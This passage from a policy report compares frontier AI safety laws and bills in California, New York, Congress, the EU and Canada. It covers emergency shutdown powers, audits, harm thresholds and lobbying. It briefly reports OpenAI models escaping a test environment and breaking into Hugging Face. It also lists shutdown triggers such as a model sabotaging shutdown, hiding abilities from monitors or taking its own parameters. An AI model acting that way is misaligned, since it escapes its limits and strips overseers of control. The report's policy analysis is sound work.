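- Report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Give its safety employees a way to raise concerns anonymously, and tell them each month what the company has done about them.

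A large developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but has to explain why and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have given the state a right to see the redacted parts, but SB 53 doesn't. A developer above the compute threshold but with less revenue only has to report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions.

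The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking SB 53 in many respects. According to Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, and large developers will have the heaviest duties. A company that already complies with SB 53 will mainly need staff to handle its filings with the Department of Financial Services and a faster way to investigate incidents, since New York allows three days to report them and California usually allows fifteen.

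## How have federal bills with emergency powers changed?

As of December 1, 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would let federal officials stop a dangerous AI model. In 2024 and 2025, senators proposed checks on models before release. In 2026, House members proposed emergency orders that could halt a model already in use. The most developed of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, became stricter in its most important parts between its first draft in June and its introduction in July. In October, a leaked draft from Anthropic proposed a weaker power, under which the government would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model.

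### The Senate bills of 2024 and 2025

Romney's Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 5616, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or hacking. The Senate text required developers to run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. A new office in the Commerce Department could then forbid a model's release if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The office did not have to show that any particular number of people might die. Developers could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and each could take 90 days.

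The power had large gaps. The list of risks did not include a model escaping its developer's control. The bill defined "deploy" as giving outsiders access to a model, so a company could have kept using a forbidden model internally. It did not expressly require developers to wait for the result of a review, although regulations could have set a timetable. The penalties were up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a forbidden model and a fine of up to $1 million a day for breaking any other rule. The bill lapsed two weeks after Romney introduced it.

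Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, followed in September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but assigns testing to the Department of Energy. The fine for failing to comply is at least $1 million a day, whereas $1 million was the most a developer could owe under Romney's bill. Developers must take part in the tests, but they could apparently still release a model that did badly. The bill has not passed either chamber.

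### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft also covered education, jobs, fraud and research. It would override state laws on AI development for three years and set up a federal centre to write voluntary standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

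Supporters of regulation disliked the exchange. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an advertising campaign in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The White House, on the other side, had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios.

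Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept only the part on frontier models and rewrote much of it.

| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders | No section on them | Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model |
| Federal standards | Voluntary | Binding minimum requirements for safety frameworks, due within 180 days |
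| Who counts as a frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| State laws overridden | Laws on AI model development, for three years | Duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |
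| Whistleblower protection | A section of its own | None |
| Failure of a model's safeguards | Reportable incident | Not on the list of reportable incidents |

The emergency power and the binding rules strengthened the text most. With voluntary standards, a company can publish a weak safety framework and follow it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements and review them at least yearly. The prison term is also new, because it applies only to people who defy an emergency order.

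The bill would also restore several requirements that California's legislators cut from SB 53. Any unauthorized access to a model's parameters and any loss of control would have to be reported within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. Developers in the bill's middle tier and above would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. This auditor would not need a federal licence.

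The rules on licensed auditors became narrower. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft required every large frontier developer to retain one. For a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in annual AI spending, that auditor would have judged whether its precautions were good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company's three-year totals of $1.8 billion in revenue and $6 billion in AI spending would put it below the top tier, so an auditor would check only whether it had followed its own framework.

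The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act calls a developer's precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, nearly the same definition as in the June draft. A licensed auditor could therefore approve a model with a real chance of causing a disaster if its expected benefits were large enough. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The auditor then gives the developer an opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the developer must include the opinion in a report to the government. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to adopt the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could.

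Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The immunity might persuade firms to enter a market that hardly exists. But it would also remove one of the main reasons for an auditor to be strict with the company paying it, and the main reason left would be the threat of losing its licence.

The June draft would have preempted a wide range of state laws, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date but covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports. A state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, would not clearly be preempted, because it concerns none of these subjects. State attorneys general who opted in could also help enforce the federal law by receiving developers' reports and suing for civil penalties.

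There is some evidence of who influenced these changes. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, who supported both versions, credited input from "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with producing a better bill. His account fits the public criticism of the June draft, but it doesn't link any specific change to a specific group or explain why the whistleblower section was removed. The sponsors dropped most of the June draft to shorten it, so they may have cut that section without anyone lobbying against it.

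### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

A licensed auditor might find that a company's internal model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus and that its safeguards often fail. If the auditor decides the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the facts, before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait.

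The order could stop the model entirely or only limit it, for example by cutting off some users or requiring a safeguard. It would also cover fine-tuned copies and new models trained largely on the original's outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. Without this rule, the company could retrain the model slightly and argue that the order no longer applied.

The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the order stands, the Secretary can replace it with a final one. Emergency orders can apply to any developer above the compute threshold, including one with no revenue. Officials could use this power as soon as the president signed the bill, because the bill sets no later starting date for it. Licensed audits would begin up to a year after the first licence.

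Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. If a provisional order expired after 45 days with no final order, the company would have lost a month and a half of business without any court considering whether the evidence was good enough. A judge reviewing a final order would ask whether it was arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, so the government could win even if the judge would have decided differently.

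The company also couldn't dispute a final order's validity when the government sued or prosecuted it for disobedience. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944) because defendants had a separate and adequate way to challenge them. A company charged with violating a provisional order would have a better constitutional argument, because it might never have had access to a court.

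Under the criminal clause, anyone who willfully violates an order or "directs, induces, or procures" a violation faces up to ten years in prison. The quoted phrase makes it easier to charge an executive who told engineers to keep a model running but did not operate it personally.

The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who is supposed to have the technical staff, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A politically motivated Secretary could therefore act on weak evidence. As partial protection, the Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders, and withdraw an order once the danger had passed.

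### Trahan's November revision

In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and require companies to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and have it audited (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

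The change to preemption may be the most important, because the federal law would become a minimum. California and New York would keep the rules they already have, and either could pass stricter ones later. Companies would again have to follow different rules in different states, which would remove much of the current bill's appeal to them. Obernolte's position matters for the same reason, since the Republican half of the July compromise was largely about uniform national rules.

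### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Earlier that week, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

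According to Anadolu Agency, the bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million in computing power at cloud prices. At the estimate of $139 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations today, and it will buy more as computing gets cheaper. The bill applies only if the company also offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A model that a laboratory uses only internally earns no revenue directly, so the bill may not cover it.

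Covered companies would have to be able to block new requests, cut off users, disable particular abilities, reduce a model's computing power or shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials would normally try to restrict a model before shutting it down. The company would carry out the order itself, and inspectors could check that it had complied.

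Under the Kill Switch Act, a covered incident can be behaviour such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitoring systems, or gaining unauthorized access to its own parameters. It can also be unintended conduct that has caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. These triggers mostly depend on what a model has already done, unlike those in the FRONTIER Act, which depend on what it might do next. A model caught disabling its monitoring software could trigger a Kill Switch order even if nobody could show that it might kill 50 people. But if tests showed that a model could help terrorists build a weapon, and no incident had occurred yet, officials would probably have to use the FRONTIER Act.

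A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order would stay in force. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million a day. For a company that earns the minimum $500 million a year, $20 million is about two weeks of sales.

The incident that prompted the bill might not have triggered its emergency provisions. Anadolu notes that these generally cover dangerous behaviour outside controlled tests, and OpenAI's models escaped during such a test. The exception is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and should be free to do so. But a model that has broken out of a test and into another company's systems is no longer in a controlled setting, and stating this explicitly would make the bill clearer.

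The two House bills would also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorize restrictions on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law specifically cited the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could argue that Homeland Security had no power to act on such a risk.

### The Senate negotiations and the SAFE AI Act

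In September, Reuters reported that Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were negotiating an AI bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) summarizes the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

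A duty of care would bring back the central idea of SB 1047, which California left out of SB 53. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because a developer that had published a good framework could still break the law through careless design. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. The senators had not yet published any text, and the reports relied mostly on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, so the terms may have changed since.

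The SAFE AI Act is also still an outline. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released it on November 19. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. The announcement does not mention prison. The bill would also include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

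Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. This proposal and Trahan's revision are two House proposals in one month that would let states go further than Congress. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican would accept this.

### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for a federal law. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework called for mandatory independent tests of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and for government authority to block or delay dangerous releases. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote the same week that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He argued that laws requiring only transparency were no longer enough.

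On October 16, Politico published the AEGIS Act, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds it much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. Under the AEGIS Act, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

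Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model by other means. It would also override state requirements for disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Outside evaluators would still have to assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves without a federal licence. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Tightening the rules later would require a new act of Congress, and the states could not fill the gap in the meantime. Hashim thinks this rigidity is indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance very quickly.

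Some parts of the draft improve on the FRONTIER Act. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways to deal with automated AI research and models that escape containment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked that auditors would work with a company continuously and have better access to its information.

### When the harm threshold limits the government

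SB 53's harm threshold, more than 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage, only determines which risks a company has to plan for and report. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use the same numbers to determine when the government may stop a model. If the threshold is too high, safety plans in California leave out some dangers, while under a federal emergency law officials have to leave a model running even when they know about a danger.

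Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order over a model likely to help hackers shut down a regional hospital network, with 20 deaths and $300 million in damage, because that harm is below the bill's threshold. The bill also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", a phrase that the June draft's definition did not include. If ten people each used a model to fatally poison ten others in unconnected attacks, 100 people would die, but no single incident would reach the threshold. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the general point that the bill's strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risks.

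The threshold is less restrictive than it looks because officials can act on a risk of harm, before 50 people have died. They must find that a risk of that much harm is foreseeable, material, and either present or impending. If an AI agent has broken into one company's network and done little damage, a Secretary could reasonably conclude that the next break-in might cost a billion dollars.

How strictly the threshold limits the government therefore depends on who decides whether a model meets it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary makes the prediction and a court reviews it leniently. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would make the prediction independently. The same words would block far more orders in Anthropic's version because judges are most likely to find the evidence too weak when they must predict a rare event with no precedent.

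One argument for a high threshold is that an order can destroy most of a company's income in a few weeks, while ordinary lawsuits can deal with smaller harms. But Congress is already considering a lower threshold in the Kill Switch Act, which sets Homeland Security's at ten deaths or $100 million. A bill could also set a lower threshold for cutting off a few users and a higher one for a complete shutdown.

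### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates reacted angrily. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected many of their comments on thezvi, called it unacceptable for Anthropic to promote such a bill while Republicans still controlled Congress. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Bullock thought it was a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other laboratories had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act at a time when political support for regulation had grown.

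Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that Anthropic's draft would protect the public less than existing law does. A state attorney general can currently ask a judge to halt a dangerous product under general laws. The draft would apparently replace this option in catastrophic cases with a federal procedure that is harder to use. Read literally, it might even let a state judge halt a model likely to kill ten people but not one likely to kill thousands.

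Calvin also objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm of stopping a model but not the harm of letting it run. This complaint is only partly fair. Federal judges already consider the harm to a defendant before they grant an injunction, and under the draft the government would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophe. But judges normally weigh the harm on both sides, so a company's lawyers could argue that Congress left one side out on purpose. Calvin reads the draft as also requiring the department to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, which would be very hard to prove in an emergency.

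Bullock's main worry about the evaluators was that, because companies choose and pay them, they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit unless they were licensed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would revoke the licence of an evaluator that had approved models without adequate precautions.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, judged the October draft against Anthropic's own June framework, which he quoted as saying that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". He found the draft weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, for example on internal use and reporting deadlines.

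Critics also objected that the draft went too far. Calvin thought its preemption clause would take away powers that state courts use against all kinds of defendants. Bullock thought the rules giving evaluators access to company information might violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and companies from unreasonable searches.

The best defence of the draft is that it would guard against abuse by the executive branch. Bullock noted that rulemaking and emergency shutdowns are the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Hashim says "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted Anthropic. A judge who did not have to defer to the Commerce Department would offer real protection against such abuse, but would also protect reckless developers. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than a government unable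 to restrain the industry.

Congress could combine the two designs by letting the Secretary stop a model for about a week, then requiring the government to convince a judge before the order could continue. That would allow a fast response and still give the company an independent hearing long before the 45 days in the FRONTIER Act.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. Amodei published an outline of new proposals on November 30, more than six weeks after the leak. Most of the dispute was about exact wording, such as how much a judge must defer to officials, so an outline commits a company to less than revised bill text does.

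### What lapses in January 2027

By early September, LegiScan showed no committee action on the FRONTIER Act. That bill, S. 2938, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will all lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Nobody had introduced Anthropic's draft or the SAFE AI Act outline as a bill, so neither can lapse.

Until then, the old Congress can still legislate. Mowshowitz had warned that these weeks were the last chance to override state laws with a Republican majority. Members of both parties were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and an AI preemption clause could be added to the same bill.

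In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass Trahan's revision in the House without any Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, so a bill the president opposed would need far more Republican support than any of these proposals has attracted so far.

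Democrats also have to decide which committee will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Moran, who worked on the Kill Switch Act, and Beyer, who worked on the SAFE AI Act, will help lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to write and promote AI bills. If Trahan's revision isn't ready before January, it will need a new number, and it will carry Obernolte's name only if he accepts her changes.

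## Were similar provisions cut in Europe and Canada?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no compute cap and no prison terms. Its strictest duties on AI models apply mainly to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whereas the European Parliament had wanted similar duties for a much wider group of models. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have let courts imprison developers. Legislators never cut those offences, but the whole bill lapsed in January 2025.

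### Parliament's rules for foundation models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft mainly regulated uses of AI. For example, it classed software for ranking job applicants as "high-risk" and set strict requirements for it, but a company that had only trained the underlying model would have had few duties. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopted their own version. Their negotiators settled the differences in trilogues, which are private meetings with the Commission.

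In September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent E.U. officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). OpenAI also asked them to drop an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. Parliament left the amendment out of the text it adopted in June 2023. An expert at European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for". But Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and some conservative members of Parliament also thought the high-risk label was too broad.

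The European Parliament approved its text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The text created a separate category for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, developers' main duty would have been to identify and reduce foreseeable dangers to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to involve independent experts in the work. There was no compute threshold, so a start-up developing a foundation model would have had the same basic duties as Google.

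### France, Germany and Italy object

By October 2023, negotiators on the EU AI Act were considering stricter rules for the most capable models and lighter ones for the rest. At a meeting on November 10, France, Germany and other large countries asked them to withdraw the rules on foundation models, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, and Parliament's negotiators walked out.

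Italy, France and Germany then circulated an informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which each developer would publish a model card, a short document on a model's abilities, limits and test results. They opposed having two tiers and wanted no sanctions at first, though the EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

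The Act needed a qualified majority in the Council, so four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population could block it. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the population, so they needed only one more government to stop the whole law.

Two start-ups had easy access to these governments. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in April 2023, employed Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser and lobbyist. Aleph Alpha, a German company, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked the government to regulate applications, not models, which became the German position. The timing and similar wording suggest the company had influence. But the German economy minister also wanted a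 European AI industry for his own reasons, and trade associations had been asking for similar limits on the rules. CCIA Europe and 14 other groups wanted the rules to cover only high-risk applications of these models.

### The 10^25 presumption

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from that week, already contained the deal's main elements. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

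Under the EU AI Act, a model counts as having systemic risk if it is about as capable as the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

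According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^21 after about 170 billion tokens, so the lowest threshold would have covered many small developers. In a statement dated the day after the deal, Hacker (2023) called 10^25 too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it.

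The threshold therefore exempted most developers from Parliament's broad duty to reduce risks. For the largest models, the deal was in some ways stricter than Parliament's text. It added a requirement to report incidents and gave enforcement to the Commission's new AI Office, whereas Parliament had planned an office that would mainly coordinate national authorities.

The threshold also covered more companies as training runs grew. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", so the threshold may not have been the company's main concern.

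### Matching requests to the text

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) compares the negotiators' drafts with position papers from Google and Microsoft, obtained through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government. Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. The table compares some of the lobbying requests with the Act as adopted.

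| Who asked | Request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | High-risk status depends on use | Granted |
| Microsoft | Remove references to independent experts | Developers test their own models; outside testers optional | Granted |
| Microsoft | Exempt models not placed on the market | Research before release exempt, but developers of systemic-risk models must consider risks from development | Partly granted |
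| Microsoft | Cover only the most capable models | Strictest duties only for systemic risk; basic duties for others | Partly granted |
| Google | Reject the separate tier for advanced models | Tier kept | Refused |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta | Cut the disclosure of copyrighted training data | Public summary of training data required | Refused |
| Aleph Alpha | Regulate applications, not models | Both regulated | Refused |
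| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, one tier and no initial sanctions | Binding duties, two tiers and fines a year after the duties began | Mostly refused |

On October 13, 2023, Microsoft asked for rules covering only the most capable models, a few days before the press reported that negotiators were considering tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that Microsoft had inside information. If so, the negotiators were already thinking about tiers when Microsoft asked, and the company was trying to narrow an existing plan.

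Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the start-ups "tipped the scales" and that the deal deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations. That is broadly right for smaller models but not for the largest ones. The start-ups' governments did not get self-regulation, but their threat to block the Act probably made Parliament more willing to accept a high threshold.

### The code of practice

The EU AI Act states the duties on systemic risk in a few lines and leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code in several drafts, with comments from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

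Meta called the second draft of the EU's AI Code of Practice "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper from early 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. The final code, published in July, requires signatories always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

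The code also brought back independent testing, which Microsoft had wanted removed from the Act. Signatories must have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions are wide, but the duty is stronger than SB 53's requirement that developers disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

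OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the EU code of practice for AI models, and Meta refused. Aleph Alpha planned to sign only the chapters on transparency and copyright because it had stopped developing frontier models, according to *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. A claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that its fault caused the damage, which is hard when the evidence is inside a complicated AI system. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the claimant proved fault, courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

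In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. On the same day, US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure was behind the EU's plans to cut regulation. Several governments had doubted that the directive was needed, so it might have failed even without lobbying from abroad.

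Victims can still use national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and does not require proof of fault. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It covers injuries and property damage, but not harms such as discrimination by a hiring system.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk uses. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

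Germany's digital ministry had asked for a one-year delay, lighter duties for smaller companies and the removal of a required assessment of effects on fundamental rights, according to MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*. The delays were at least that long. But the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were also late, which gave even supporters of the Act a reason to wait.

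The Omnibus delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements but not its duties on developers of frontier models, which are the part of the Act most like the American bills. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements, while the model's developer has had duties since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of new models since August 2026. Under a regulation that took effect that month, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can demand access to the model and its source code.

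### Why Europe uses fines

The AI Act relies on administrative fines, which the Commission imposes on developers of general-purpose models without a criminal trial. Companies can challenge these fines in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission never proposed a prison term, so there is no sign that lobbyists removed one.

The EU has limited power over criminal law. Its treaties let it set minimum rules for some offences, but it must do so through directives, which member states turn into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, and is based mainly on the EU's power over its internal market. Member states can pass their own criminal laws on AI. In 2025, Italy made spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by one to five years in prison, but that law concerns people who misuse AI rather than those who train frontier models.

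### Canada's criminal offences

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. AIDA had no compute threshold. Most of its duties applied to "high-impact systems", a term the government would define later by regulation. AIDA contained three serious offences and a set of regulatory ones.

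| Offence | Mental state requirement | Result required | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using illegally obtained personal information to develop or run an AI system | Knowing or believing that it came from a crime | None | Five years less a day |
| Making a system available that is likely to cause serious harm, without lawful excuse | Knowledge or recklessness | Serious physical or psychological harm, or substantial property damage | Five years less a day |
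| Making a system available to defraud the public | Intent to defraud and to cause substantial economic loss to a person | The loss | Five years less a day |
| Breaking the bill's regulatory duties | None, but due diligence is a defence | None | None; fines only |

The maximum prison sentence was five years less a day, and Canada's constitution guarantees a jury trial only when the maximum is five years or more. A company convicted of one of the three serious offences faced a fine of up to C$25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

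AIDA's offence of making a harmful system available was the closest to the American proposals. Suppose a company's tests showed that its medical chatbot sometimes recommended fatal doses, and an executive who had read the results released it anyway. If a patient then died, prosecutors could have charged the executive without showing that any official had told the company to stop. Sanders and Casar's bill also punishes recklessness, but it doesn't require that anyone be hurt. Unlike the harm thresholds in the American bills, AIDA's offence had no minimum number of victims.

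AIDA also let the minister order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created "a serious risk of imminent harm". The minister did not need a court's approval first.

### Amendments that never reached a vote

Critics complained that the bill left too much to later regulations. In October 2023 Champagne told the House of Commons industry committee that he would amend it, and he sent the proposed wording in November. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact systems, including those used in hiring, health care and policing. They added duties for general-purpose systems, brought the bill closer to the EU's AI Act and clarified the role of a new AI and Data Commissioner. None of the main changes in his letters concerned the prison terms.

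Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified to the committee in February 2024. They argued that the bill did not separate high-risk systems clearly enough from low-risk ones, and Meta objected to including systems that moderate or rank online content. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged Parliament to pass the bill quickly.

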